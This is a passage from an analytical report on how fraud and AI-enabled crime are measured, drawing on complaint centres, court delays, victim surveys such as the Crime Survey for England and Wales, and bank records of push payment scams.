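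The 956 reports are about 0.3% of the direct reports that Report Fraud receives in a year, compared with 2.2% at IC3. This sevenfold gap is probably due more to how each centre defines an AI-related report than to how much criminals use AI, especially as many of the same people abroad target both countries. Report Fraud counts a report when the victim names AI as a factor in the fraud, while IC3 counts any complaint that mentions AI. IC3 also covers only online crime, while Report Fraud covers all fraud.

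### Interpol's 55%

In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. That is 25 times the American share.

The figure accompanies INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). For that assessment, INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries and 36 responded, with a response rate of 94% in West Africa and 56% in East Africa. Police, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities gave the answers, which INTERPOL then compared with data from companies such as Fortinet and Mastercard. Its judgement about AI therefore starts with reports from officials, whereas the FBI and the City of London Police rely on reports from victims.

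Officials could know more than victims, because they see many cases and sometimes seize an offender's computer. But INTERPOL also reports that national units often lack the technical capability to deal with AI-generated content, and that police readiness for AI is alarmingly low. Such agencies can't have confirmed AI use in more than half of their cases by examining the evidence. Neither the announcement nor the assessment's account of its methods defines "AI-enabled" or explains how agencies were to identify such cases.

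In the survey's breakdown of reported cases, online scams made up 17%, sextortion and harassment 14%, identity theft and financial fraud 14%, and business email compromise 10%. These four types add up to 55%, which may be a coincidence, since other combinations of the eleven categories do too. If the claimed 55% is a share of cases, AI would have to feature in every case of these four types, or in some other 55% of cases. It seems more likely that officials were describing kinds of crime in which they think offenders now use AI.

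INTERPOL's figure and the American one do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. INTERPOL says that fraudsters based in Africa use AI to write convincing emails to businesses in Europe and North America. If so, some of the Americans who complained to IC3 about business email compromise received such emails, yet almost none of them mentioned AI. The low American share is therefore weak evidence against widespread AI use in email fraud. INTERPOL's 55% is also weak evidence for it, because the figure seems to rest on officials' impressions, and agencies seeking money for training have some reason to rate the threat highly.

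The true share in either place is probably between 2% and 55%, a range too wide to be of much use.

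## Prosecutions and convictions

Complaint centres rely on victims' accounts of how a fraud worked, which a court can test. If prosecutors prove that a man cloned a voice to steal money, the evidence of the method no longer depends on the victim's guess. But new methods usually appear in court records later than in complaints, and court records often don't mention the method.

Researchers encountered this delay decades ago when studying whether treatment programmes stop people from reoffending. They often compared each person's police records from before and after the programme. Kleinman and Lukoff (1981), in *Official Crime Data*, found that offences could take a considerable time to reach those records, and warned that data collected soon after treatment would probably undercount the crimes of that period.

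Suppose a programme to reduce reoffending has no effect. Its participants commit 100 offences in the year before it and 100 in the year after, and all 200 eventually reach their criminal records. The earlier offences are already recorded, but the later ones are recorded after exponentially distributed delays averaging six months. A researcher who checks the records at the end of the second year will find about 57 of the later offences, and may report that the programme cut crime by 43%. If she checks a year later, she will find about 94.

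This can happen even when crime is not growing. The researcher sorts offences by the date they happened, and some of the newest have not yet appeared in the data. Annual tables of convictions sort by the date the case ended, so each total mixes crimes from several earlier years. These older cases keep the total up for an established crime, but a new method does not have any.

### From investigation to verdict

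In England and Wales, fraud victims wait 18 months on average for a decision on whether to charge anyone, about eight times as long as in the average criminal case. The barrister Jonathan Fisher gave the 18-month figure in an independent review for the government, according to New Law Journal's *Fisher review urges tough action on digital fraud* (2026). Spotlight on Corruption's *Take the fight to the fraudsters says Fisher review* measures the wait from the opening of the investigation, so it excludes any months a victim spent believing in invented profits before then.

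For comparison, the average time to a charge or summons in the year to March 2025 was 29 days for theft, 57 for violence and 434 for rape, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Most of the eighteen months (about 550 days) is probably police work, because Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) figures show that prosecutors took a mean of only 43 days to authorise a charge in early 2026, once the police had referred a case. That average covers all crimes, and prosecutors may well take longer over fraud.

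The court stage adds about six months. In the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, the median time at the end of 2025 was 181 days from charge to completion and 346 days from offence to completion, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal* gives almost identical figures for a later quarter, 183 and 346 days.

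These medians cover every kind of offence, and fraud cases take longer. Of the fraud cases open in the Crown Court at the end of 2025, 38% had been open for a year or more, the highest share of any offence group. In Northern Ireland, which has a separate court system, the median for fraud alone was 549 days in 2025–26, the longest of twelve offence groups, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Justice (2026).

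Only 1% of reported frauds lead to any criminal justice outcome, according to Solicitors Journal's *Fraud in the digital age revealed*, another account of Fisher's findings. The BBC's *Fraud victims 'are being failed' by justice system* reports 1.2 million recorded frauds in the year to June 2025 and fewer than 13,000 prosecutions. Many of those prosecutions must have concerned frauds from earlier years.

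In the year to March 2026, victims mentioned AI in 956 reports to Report Fraud. At a rate of 1%, about ten of these would lead to a charge or some other outcome. If a charge takes 18 months and a verdict six more, a fraud that police began to investigate in October 2025 would reach a verdict in about October 2027. Finding no convictions from those reports in December 2026 is therefore to be expected, whether or not the victims were right about AI.

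In the year to September 2025, the median time from charge to the end of the case in U.S. federal courts was 14.0 months for 6,130 fraud defendants, compared with 6.9 months for all defendants, according to U.S. Courts' *Table D-10*. The median for computer fraud was 16.6 months, but there were only 33 defendants nationwide. The 18 who pleaded guilty had a median of 29.8 months. Judges or prosecutors dismissed the cases of 14 others, with a median of 3.7 months, which lowers the computer fraud median.

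Federal white-collar cases also take a long time to reach a charge. *Addressing White Collar and Corporate Crime* (Artello and Albanese, 2024) reports that in fiscal year 2022 they took an average of 452 days from an investigating agency's referral to the filing of charges, more than three times the average for all federal prosecutions. Adding the median of 14 months in court gives about 29 months from referral to outcome. This sum is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but it is close to a figure from TRAC, a research group that obtains federal case records. TRAC found that FBI-referred cases that ended in a sentence or an acquittal in March 2025 had taken an average of 810 days, or about 27 months. Neither figure includes the investigation before referral.

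### The cases that have not finished

The times to completion above cover only cases that have ended, so they leave out the slowest ones. In November 2026 the UK's Serious Fraud Office charged eight people over a £251 million fraud at London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that had collapsed seven years earlier (Prickett, 2026, *UK Serious Fraud Office charges eight people for $329M fraud*). That case will not count towards any median until it ends.

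For a new method, leaving out unfinished cases makes the courts look faster than they are. If five offenders all use it in January 2024, and their cases take one, two, four, five and eight years to finish, the average is four years. A researcher who looks in early 2027 would find only two completed cases, which took a year and a half on average. The cases that finish first will also tend to be the simplest, with a local suspect who pleads guilty.

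Average times also depend on the starting date. In a parliamentary answer published by Parallel Parliament as *Fraud* (2023), the minister Edward Argar warned that averages measured from the offence are longer because they include crimes that victims reported months or years later. He offered times from charge to completion as an alternative. Those are better for judging the courts, but they leave out delays in discovering and reporting crimes.

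### When there is no law to break

Some conduct can't appear in court records under its own name because no law covers it. The legal lag is the time between the first documented case of the conduct and the date when prosecutors can charge it as such.

A British hacking case shows how long the delay can be. In 1984 and 1985 Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used an engineer's identity number and password to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. They reached the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox. Britain had no law against unauthorised access to a computer, so prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. The prosecutors argued that by sending the password the two men had made a "false instrument", a term that covered discs, tapes and other devices that record or store information.

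A jury convicted both men in 1986, and the judge fined them. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987. Lord Lane, who gave the judgment, described the conduct as gaining access by a trick, which was not a crime, and left it to Parliament to change the law. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision in April 1988 because Prestel's computer held the password only for the moment it needed to check it, which the Lords considered too brief to count as recording or storing anything.

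The Computer Misuse Act took effect in August 1990, more than five years after the intrusions. The courts then needed time to settle what it meant. In 1991 a judge dismissed one of the first prosecutions, of a man who had entered a discount for himself on a former employer's computer, because the judge read the Act as covering only the use of one computer to get into another. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading the following year.

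British conviction tables for the mid-1980s would show no hackers. The only two convictions of hackers were for forgery, and the appeal judges overturned both.

Identity theft in the United States had a similar gap, although some of the conduct was already illegal. Before 1998, federal law covered fake identity documents but not the use of another person's details, such as a Social Security number. The Department of Justice describes a convicted felon who ran up more than $100,000 of credit card debt in another man's name and bought houses and handguns with it. He called his victim and taunted him that identity theft was not a federal crime. He served a short sentence for making a false statement to get a gun.

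Identity theft was already common when Congress made it a federal crime in October 1998. The fraud department at Trans Union, a large credit bureau, received about 35,000 inquiries in 1992 and about 523,000 in 1997, and about two thirds concerned identity fraud. Federal law therefore lagged the crime by at least six years. State law lagged less, since Arizona had passed its own statute in 1996. The other official counts took longer, as the national victim survey first included questions about identity theft in 2004 and the police code came a decade after that.

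A smaller gap of this kind remains in England and Wales. Rozenberg (2026) explains in a column on Fisher's review that people whose identities a criminal has used do not count as victims of fraud unless they lose money. Fisher recommends a new offence of identity-based impersonation. If Parliament creates it, its count will start from zero, as counts did under the American law on cloned phones.

Fisher thinks the Fraud Act 2006 is otherwise broadly adequate. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026), most trials under it will still depend on whether someone acted dishonestly to make a gain or cause a loss, whatever form the fraud took. Prosecutors could therefore charge voice-cloning fraud from the day someone first tried it, but as with Ruth's caller, a conviction would not show the method.

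### What a charge leaves out

American wire fraud law is similarly broad. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to defraud, intent to defraud and the use of an electronic communication, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message. TRAC's *White Collar Crime Convictions for October 2025* lists wire fraud as the lead charge for 122 of the 397 white-collar defendants whose cases ended in the district courts. Prosecutors also sort white-collar cases by type. The largest type that month was "Fraud-Other", with 23.4% of convictions, and computer fraud made up 2.7%, or about eleven people.

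GAO found that agencies track cybercrime inconsistently, partly because cybercrime does not always correspond to a particular offence. A hacker who steals money may appear in the statistics under computer fraud, wire fraud or identity theft, depending on which charge the prosecutor thinks is easiest to prove.

The method may still appear in an indictment, at trial or in a judge's sentencing remarks. But trials are rare. Of the 6,130 federal fraud defendants in the year to September 2025, 88% pleaded guilty. A prosecutor who already has the bank records and a guilty plea has little reason to pay an expert to show that a voice was synthetic.

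Court papers in the United States may start to mention AI more often. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. Prosecutors who follow that policy have a reason to mention AI in court papers, so counts of AI cases based on searches of those papers should rise somewhat even if criminals use AI no more often.

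### The first convictions

Courts don't index cases by method, so the first known conviction for a new method is usually the first one that a journalist or press office noticed. The table gives early convictions for three recent methods. Earlier convictions may exist under ordinary charges, which would make the lags shorter.

| Method | First documented use | Early conviction | Lag | Offence in the court record |
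| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIM-swap theft | South African bank thefts, reported by 2008 | Joel Ortiz, California, January 2019 | About 11 years | Identity theft, hacking and grand theft (as charged) |
| Malware written with a chatbot | Forum posts, December 2022 | Ryuki Hayashi, Tokyo, October 2024 | 22 months | Making a computer virus |
| Cloned voice | Theft from a British energy firm, March 2019 | Dazhon Darien, Maryland, April 2025 | About 6 years | Disturbing the operations of a school |

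In a SIM swap, a thief gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card he controls, and so receives the security codes that protect the victim's accounts. Ortiz, a student, stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency this way. The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting date. By January 2013, the Federal Trade Commission was receiving more than 1,000 reports a month of hijacked or fraudulently opened phone accounts. Counting from then, the lag is six years, though those reports included frauds other than SIM swaps.

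Hayashi had no background in programming when he used chatbots to write a malicious program in March 2023. Japan had made creating a computer virus a crime in 2011, so prosecutors did not need a new law. The starting date of December 2022 is less certain, because the forum users who showed off tools that month may never have used them on a victim.

The first documented voice-cloning theft rests on an insurer's account. The head of a British energy firm sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, and the insurer attributed the voice to AI. Darien, a school athletics director, made a fake recording of his principal apparently ranting about pupils and staff. The name of his offence does not show that it involved AI. Because his case was not a theft, six years is too short a measure of how long courts take to convict a voice-cloning fraudster.

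In all three cases the courts were fairly quick once there was a suspect. Ortiz accepted a plea deal within seven months of his arrest. Hayashi was convicted 19 months after he wrote the program, and Darien 15 months after the recording spread. In the two longer cases, most of the delay came before the police had caught anyone they could convict. It helped that the offenders lived in the country that prosecuted them, unlike many online fraudsters.

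Even well-documented AI use may not lead to a conviction. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The political consultant Steven Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, so conviction statistics do not include the case.

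### Which cases the authorities pursue

Court figures also depend on which cases prosecutors choose to pursue. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023* (Motivans, 2025) notes that US attorneys consider their resources and the Justice Department's priorities when they decide whether to prosecute. They prosecuted 61% of the suspects in matters they concluded in fiscal year 2023.

*Data Reveals Pivot In Feds Financial Fraud Priorities* (Hinton and Huffman, 2026) counts traditional financial fraud prosecutions by the Justice Department's Fraud Section and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. After three years of decline, there were 51 in 2025, against a ten-year average of 73. Hinton and Huffman do not think the fall is merely cyclical, and they examine how it fits with changes in the department's policy and organisation. Over the same three years, the losses that victims reported to IC3 doubled,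 from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion. The two sets of figures cover different kinds of fraud, but a reader could not infer the rise in reported losses from the prosecution counts.

Convictions can move in the opposite direction from prosecutions. TRAC found 10% more white-collar convictions in October 2025 than a year earlier, and 64% more than five years earlier. Part of the five-year rise must be a recovery from 2020, when the pandemic closed courts. Many of those convicted in 2025 had been charged a year or more before, under earlier priorities.

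China offers a clearer example of a count that reflects enforcement. On 24 July 2026 Jiang Guoli, head of the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau, announced that police had investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to generate online rumours in the first half of the year. They had dealt with more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). Jiang was describing a campaign that also covered deepfake scams, identity fraud and data theft, but Xinhua gives a number only for rumours.

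Rumour cases do not show that rumours are the most common AI-enabled crime in China, because rumours are public and police can look for them without waiting for a victim to come forward. Police can also act quickly. In May 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to write false stories about a train crash, less than a month after the stories appeared. A fraud victim might not have noticed the loss in that time.

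The Chinese cases aren't convictions either. Chinese police can detain people without trial for several days for spreading rumours, and "dealt with" may cover such punishments as well as prosecutions. Some of this conduct would not be a crime in many other countries. Comparing the 170 cases with Report Fraud's 956 reports would therefore be a poor way to judge which country has more AI misuse. If the ministry announces 340 cases for the next half-year, the doubling may come from more AI-written rumours or from more police working on them.

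## Victim surveys

Victim surveys depend much less on police priorities, and they can include people who told neither the police nor their bank. But they record only the crimes that their questions cover, and a sample of ordinary size contains few victims of rare crimes.

### Inside the Crime Survey for England and Wales

Interviewers for the Crime Survey visit a random sample of households and question one adult in each, according to the archive record for ONS's *Crime Survey for England and Wales, Fraud Field Trial, 2015*. They aim to interview 35,000 adults a year, according to a presentation on the Council of Europe website. England and Wales have about 49 million adults, so someone like Ruth has about a one in 1,400 chance of being interviewed in any given year.

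The interview begins with short screening questions about whether particular things have happened to the respondent in the past 12 months. If the respondent answers yes to any of them, the interviewer asks for a description and details of the incident. Coders then use these answers to decide which offence it was, if any.

The number of fraud victims a survey counts depends heavily on its coding rules. The minutes and papers in the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Crime Statistics Advisory Committee* (2015) explain that ONS tried to follow the police counting rules on attempts. A person who only receives a phishing email does not count as a victim, but one who starts to respond and then backs out does. ONS departed from the police rules on refunded card fraud, where it treats the cardholder as the victim. The police count such a case only if the card company reports it.

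The 12-month recall period makes the figures older than they look. The estimates that ONS released in October 2026 came from interviews between July 2025 and June 2026, so they covered crimes from July 2024 to May 2026. On average, those crimes happened in the middle of 2025, about 16 months before publication. ONS (2015) acknowledged that the survey tends to lag short-term trends for this reason.

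The survey also averages twice, over the year of interviews and over each respondent's previous 12 months. If crimes using a method double every 6 months, the estimate is 29% of the rate at the end of the interviews. At publication 16 weeks later, it is about 19% of the current rate, compared with about 35% for a year's total of prompt police reports.

Some respondents also mistakenly report crimes that happened before the 12 months began, which survey researchers call telescoping, while others forget small losses. These errors push estimates in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

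### When there is no question to answer

Until 2015 the main screening questions did not cover fraud. A man interviewed in 2012 who had lost £3,000 to a fake online shop could truthfully have answered no to questions about burglary, stolen cars and violence. His loss would not have added to the headline estimate of crime, even if a million other people had lost money in the same way.

Interviewers now ask about fraud, but the published categories do not separate voice-cloning cases like Ruth's from ordinary phone scams. A wave of such cases would raise the fraud total, and readers could not tell why from the survey.

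A survey question about a new criminal method misses any crime that is not on the survey's screening list. The National Academies panel considered adding a marker for computer involvement to the form that interviewers in the American national survey fill in about each crime. But interviewers fill in the form only for people who have already reported a crime on the screening list, so the marker would show which thefts and assaults involved a computer and miss most cybercrime. Adding cybercrime to the screening list would fix that, but it would mean many more long interviews, and the panel did not think the benefit clearly justified them.

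The British survey had changed little in 30 years, to keep its figures comparable. ONS had to consider that new questions can affect people's answers to the old ones, for example by tiring them before they have mentioned a burglary.

The survey covered some fraud before 2015. From 2005–06, interviewers asked separate questions about bank and credit card fraud, and ONS reported the results apart from the main count. They showed card fraud peaking in about 2009 and then falling as chip cards spread. This closely matches the losses the card industry reported, so the survey could measure fraud once it included questions about it.

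Adding questions to the survey would not capture business email compromise, because the survey covers households and the victims are mostly firms. The 2024 round of the Home Office's separate Economic Crime Survey, which ONS cites, found that 7% of businesses with employees had suffered mandate fraud in the previous 12 months. Mandate fraud, in which a criminal gets a firm to change the bank details it uses for a payment, is how most business email compromise makes money.

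### How England and Wales added fraud

A 2011 review by the National Statistician called for better measurement of fraud and cybercrime, and ONS set up a project to work on this in 2014. From April 2015, ONS asked half of the survey's respondents new screening questions. Between 20 May and 9 August, it tested these questions together with the longer follow-up questions and the coding in a field trial of just over 2,000 households.

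ONS published the trial estimates on 15 October 2015. They came to 5.1 million frauds and 2.5 million computer misuse offences, such as hacking and virus infections, in a year. The existing headline estimate for all other crime in the survey was 6.5 million.

Publicity about the trial estimates was confused. Wall (2015), in *It's about time cybercrimes appeared in crime figures*, attributed a 40% jump in crime to counting these offences for the first time. But ONS had not added the estimates to its headline figure, which had fallen by 8%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ONS Report Reveals 2.5 Million Cases of Cybercrime* pointed out.

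ONS added the full set of questions to the live survey on 1 October 2015, again for half the sample. The trial had found no effect on answers about traditional crimes, but ONS wanted to protect its long-running figures in case one appeared.

| Released | Interviews | People asked about fraud | Frauds | Computer misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015 (trial) | May to August 2015 | Just over 2,000 | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |
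| July 2016 | October 2015 to March 2016 | 9,163 | 3.8 million | 2.0 million |
| January 2017 | October 2015 to September 2016 | About 17,800 | 3.6 million | 2.0 million |
| January 2018 | October 2016 to September 2017 | Half the sample | 3.2 million | 1.5 million |

The January 2017 release was the first with a full year of answers. ONS put crime at 6.2 million offences on the old basis and 11.8 million on the new one. Its statistician John Flatley stressed that nobody should compare the larger number with earlier years. A paper to the ONS advisory committee had already warned in December 2015 that the survey would measure much more crime, which did not mean that there was more crime.

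That paper also suggested estimating ten years of past fraud from the card questions. The series ONS publishes today starts in the year to March 2017, so it cannot show how fast fraud grew while the internet was spreading.

The first year-on-year comparison came in January 2018, more than two years after the questions were introduced, and showed that fraud had fallen by 10% and computer misuse by 24%. Anyone who took the new headline as evidence of a crime wave would have misjudged both the level and the direction of these crimes.

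The first official estimate of computer misuse came in July 2016, about 31 years after the Prestel intrusions of 1984 and 1985. The delay did little harm at first because few households had a computer, but by 2005 it left a lot of crime uncounted.

### Why the trial figures were higher

ONS says the trial and the later estimates are not comparable, because the trial sample was so small and ONS developed a more sophisticated coding process after the trial.

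Sampling error could explain part of the gap between 5.1 million and 3.8 million frauds, but probably not all of it. With about 2,000 interviews, each respondent represented some 23,000 adults, so the 5.1 million figure is based on only about 220 incidents described to interviewers. An estimate from a sample like that could easily be off by 15% or 20%, which would bring 5.1 million down to a little over 4 million.

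A real fall in fraud is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two groups of respondents were describing overlapping periods. Some of the gap must therefore come from coders accepting incidents in the trial that they would later have rejected. The first estimate of a new crime can be too high by a third even when competent people produce it from a random sample.

There is good evidence that the later version was about right. The new questions implied that 4.8% of card owners had been victims of bank or card fraud in the year to March 2016, close to the 4.7% from the older card questions.

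### Who reports

The survey also shows how much fraud goes unreported. In its first official results, only around one-fifth of fraud victims said they had told the police or Action Fraud.

Even that figure may be too high. Action Fraud recorded 222,502 frauds that year, about one for every seventeen in the survey. Some of the missing reports presumably reached a local police station but were not passed on. Others may never have been made, since ONS lists among its known errors people who say they went to the police when they didn't. In the American fraud survey of 2017, 14% of victims said they had told the police.

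### The American supplements

The United States has a much larger survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers roughly 240,000 people a year. Its core questions are about violence and theft. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department agency responsible for the survey, measures identity theft and fraud with extra sets of questions, called supplements, that interviewers ask for a few months every few years.

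| Topic | Interviews | Published | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity theft (questions in the main survey) | 2004 | April 2006 | 3.6 million households |
| Identity theft | 2008 | December 2010 | 11.7 million people, over two years |
| Identity theft | 2012 | December 2013 | 16.6 million people |
| Identity theft | 2014 | September 2015 | 17.6 million people |
| Identity theft | 2016 | January 2019 | 26 million people |
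| Fraud | 2017 | April 2021 | 3 million people |
| Identity theft | 2018 | April 2021 | 23 million people |
| Identity theft | 2021 | October 2023 | 23.9 million people |

Most of the apparent growth in identity theft in the early rows of this table comes from changes in the survey questions. The 2004 figure counts households, while the 2008 figure counts individuals and covers two years. From 2012, interviewers asked individuals about a single year. The number of victims was 44% higher in 2021 than in 2012, after peaking in 2016.

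Credit bureaus were dealing with identity theft on a large scale by 1992, at least 12 years before the survey first included a question about it and at least 14 years before the first survey figure was published.

The fraud supplement is a better guide to what might happen with a fast-moving method. Respondents at the end of 2017 described fraud from the previous 12 months. The results came out in April 2021, when the average fraud in them was almost four years old. A method that doubled every year would by then have been 15 times as common as the results implied.

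The supplement sorts frauds by what the victim thought was happening, such as an investment, a job, a charity appeal or a romance. These categories remain usable over time because fraudsters will keep inventing fake charities whatever technology they use, but for the same reason a change in technology does not show up in them. The American estimate of 3 million victims looks low next to the British figures partly because it includes only people who lost money and leaves out most card fraud, which is counted as identity theft.

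The National Academies panel thought supplements were the best place for questions about cybercrime. It recommended that the Bureau consider running supplements more often, or adding one on cybercrime, if it can get the funding.

### Did online crime hide the fall in crime?

Burglary, car theft and violence have fallen a long way in most rich countries since the 1990s. In England and Wales, total crime in the victim survey peaked in 1995 and had fallen by 66% by the year to June 2015. Surveys and police records missed most online crime during those years, so some criminologists suspected that part of the fall was an illusion.

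Tcherni and colleagues (2016) made this case for the United States in *The Dark Figure of Online Property Crime*, arguing that property crime may have been changing form rather than disappearing, and that official figures were missing the new form. Supporting evidence comes from the 2012 identity theft supplement, which put losses at $24.7 billion. All the burglaries, car thefts and other thefts in the main survey cost victims about $14 billion.

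That comparison is about money, but the fall in crime was mostly a fall in the number of offences. About 85% of the identity theft incidents in 2012 involved the misuse of an existing account, typically a credit card. It is reasonable to call these incidents crimes, but they are not much like burglaries, because banks usually refund the losses.

In *Crime Drop or Police Recording Flop?*, Caneppele and Aebi (2017) compared police records with victim surveys, mainly in Europe. The surveys contained a large amount of online crime, and of "hybrid" crime that takes place partly online, which the police figures scarcely registered. Caneppele and Aebi think the fall in offline crime is real, but that police statistics are a poor guide to total crime. Differences between surveys make the exact size of the gap uncertain. A post on a BioMed Central blog criticizes European cybercrime surveys for all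 wording their questions differently, and suggests that statistical agencies should agree on identical ones.

In *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, Farrell and Birks (2018) rejected the bolder claim that crime fell because offenders gave up burglary for the internet. Their main objection is that crime began to fall in the early 1990s, when few people were online and there was little for a criminal to steal there. They also doubted that car thieves and burglars had the skills or inclination to become online fraudsters. Farrell has long argued that better security, such as car immobilisers, explains much of the fall.

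Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2019) replied that Farrell and Birks had argued against the wrong hypothesis. The internet might have reduced street crime without any offender switching to cybercrime, because teenagers began spending their evenings at home on screens. This is plausible for the 2000s and 2010s, but the fall in street crime was well under way before then. Victim surveys can't settle whether offenders switched, because victims rarely know what crimes the offender committed before.

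Victim surveys help show how far online crime offset the fall in other crime. In England and Wales, the estimated total for 1995 was about 19 million offences, excluding fraud and computer misuse. In the year to September 2016 it was 11.8 million including both, so total crime would have fallen by about 38% even if there had been no fraud or computer misuse in 1995. Those two categories made up 5.6 million offences in the 2016 total, less than half of the fall of nearly 13 million in everything else. Because people were already stealing cards and forging cheques in 1995, the increase in fraud offset even less of that fall.

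The hiding theory is more plausible over a shorter period. Maguire and McVie thought that the survey might have shown crime rising if it had included fraud earlier. The old headline total, which left out fraud and computer misuse, was about 9.3 million in 2009–10. The full total was 11.8 million in 2016, so it had risen only if there were fewer than 2.5 million frauds and computer misuse offences in 2009–10. But there were about 2.5 million bank and card frauds alone in 2015–16, and the older card questions show that a larger share of people had suffered card fraud in 2009–10. Unless victims then suffered far fewer frauds each, total crime probably did not rise.

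The total has continued to fall since the survey began to count everything, from 11.2 million offences in the year to March 2017 to 9.7 million in the year to June 2026. Fraud rose by 34% over the same period. The total can fall while an online crime grows, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the growth.

### How rare is too rare

The survey interviews one in every 1,400 adults, so a new method must have thousands of victims a year before interviewers can expect to meet more than one or two of them. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the survey reaches its target of 35,000 interviews, that each victim suffers one offence, and that every victim remembers it and knows which method the offender used.

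| Offences in a year | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 1,400 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 7 | Under 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 36 | Practically zero |

Finding a case is much easier than measuring a trend. If a method rose from 10,000 victims to 20,000, the number in the sample would rise from about 7 to 14, a difference that can easily arise by chance. ONS prefers police figures even for robbery, which is much more common, because the survey estimate fluctuates from year to year. Its estimate of 54,000 robberies in the year to June 2026 is based on perhaps 40 incidents in the sample.

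Surveys are even more likely to miss a new method when victims don't recognise it. If 10,000 people lose money to a cloned voice and only one in ten realises the voice was cloned, interviewers can learn of about 1,000 cases at most. The chance that the sample includes none of those 1,000 victims is then about 49%. If a survey finds no cases, what that rules out depends on assumptions such as the share of victims who recognise the method.

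Enlarging a victim survey's sample would add few AI-related cases. The 22,364 complaints that IC3 labelled as AI-related in 2025 would come to about 20 people in a survey the size of the American one, and doubling the sample would raise that to about 40, at great expense. Surveys may also miss victims who decline to take part. In 2015–16, 72% of the adults whom the British interviewers approached took part, and ONS thought that people who had lost large sums might be especially unwilling to let a stranger into their home.

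### Asking about AI

The ONS does not publish an estimate for AI-enabled crime. Its most detailed fraud results, from March 2026, show how the offender first made contact (by phone, online, by email, by text or in person) but not whether the voice or face was real. The new questions on sexual victimisation cover the sharing of intimate images, but the published definition does not distinguish fake images from genuine ones.

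Ministers therefore have little data to draw on. In March 2026 an MP asked about trends in online fraud, including investment fraud that uses deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. The minister, Jarvis, began his answer with an ONS estimate that nearly half of all frauds in the year to March 2024 were online-enabled, a category that includes fake concert tickets as well as investment scams that use deepfakes of celebrities.

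The US survey rounds on fraud in 2017 and identity theft in 2021 both took place before voice cloning was cheap and easy to use, so they could not have found much of it even if they had included the right question.

Other organisations ask about AI, but their questions do not produce a count of crimes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2024 that 43% of people aged 16 and over thought they had seen a deepfake online in the previous six months. Seeing a deepfake does not make someone a victim of crime, and some respondents will have been mistaken about what they saw.

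Starling Bank (2024) reported that 28% of British adults had been the target of a voice-cloning scam in the past year, based on a survey of about 3,000 people that it had commissioned. In England and Wales that would be nearly 14 million people, about three times the ONS estimate for all types of fraud. Part of the difference is that "target" includes people who ignored the call, whom ONS would leave out. But most people can't tell why a call sounded odd, and respondents who have just learned from the questionnaire what voice cloning is may well decide it happened to them. The bank was also launching a campaign against such scams at the time. The 28% figure is nearly useless as a measure of how common they are.

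The ONS results give a rough upper limit on the number of frauds that started with a phone call, where most cloned voices would appear. There were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. The victim had some contact with the offender in 21% of them, and a phone call was the first contact in 39% of those. That is about 340,000 frauds, or around 245 incidents in a full sample. If criminals had used cloned voices in one in twenty of those calls, the sample would include about 12 cases, and fewer after allowing for victims who suspected nothing.

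## Losses reported by banks, companies and insurers

Ruth's bank made the £2,400 payment from her account, so it has a record of it. For stolen cards, bank records are a much better source than a survey that reaches one adult in 1,400. But British banks published no figures for frauds like Ruth's until 2017, and the main reason seems to be that customers bore the losses.

Ruth suffered authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making a bank transfer. A transfer is a "push" payment because the payer tells the bank to send the money, whereas a shop collects ("pulls") a card payment. If the caller had broken into Ruth's account and sent the money himself, the payment would have been unauthorised, and her bank would normally have had to refund it.

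### Transfer scams before 2017

Britain's Faster Payments system opened in May 2008. It cut the time for a transfer between banks from days to seconds, which also helped criminals move stolen money on before anyone could freeze it. In 2016 the system still checked only that the account existed and did not check the name the payer had entered.

On 23 September 2016 Which? sent the Payment Systems Regulator a "super-complaint", which the regulator had to answer within 90 days. The complaint, *Consumer safeguards in the market for push payments* (2016), asked for banks to bear more of the losses from push payment scams. The regulator replied that December in *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint* (2016). It had asked the six largest providers of bank accounts how many of their customers had fallen for such scams in the past year, and only a few could say. The operators of the payment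 systems collected no figures. The regulator therefore had to put together estimates from several sources.

| Basis of the estimate | APP scams in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Records of the few banks that had them, scaled up | 48,000 |
| ONS analysis of Crime Survey interviews | 43,000 |
| Industry analysis of Action Fraud reports | 47,000 |
| ONS analysis of Action Fraud reports | Tens of thousands, possibly over 100,000 |
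| Survey of about 2,000 adults for the regulator | 855,000 |

Three of the estimates are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure of 47,000 includes only cases that victims reported to the police. Roughly one in five fraud victims told the Crime Survey that they had reported the fraud. If APP victims reported at the same rate, there were about 235,000 scams. If the Crime Survey estimate came from the first six months of fraud interviews, it would rest on only about nine incidents. ONS thought the estimate was probably too low, again because victims may decline to take part.

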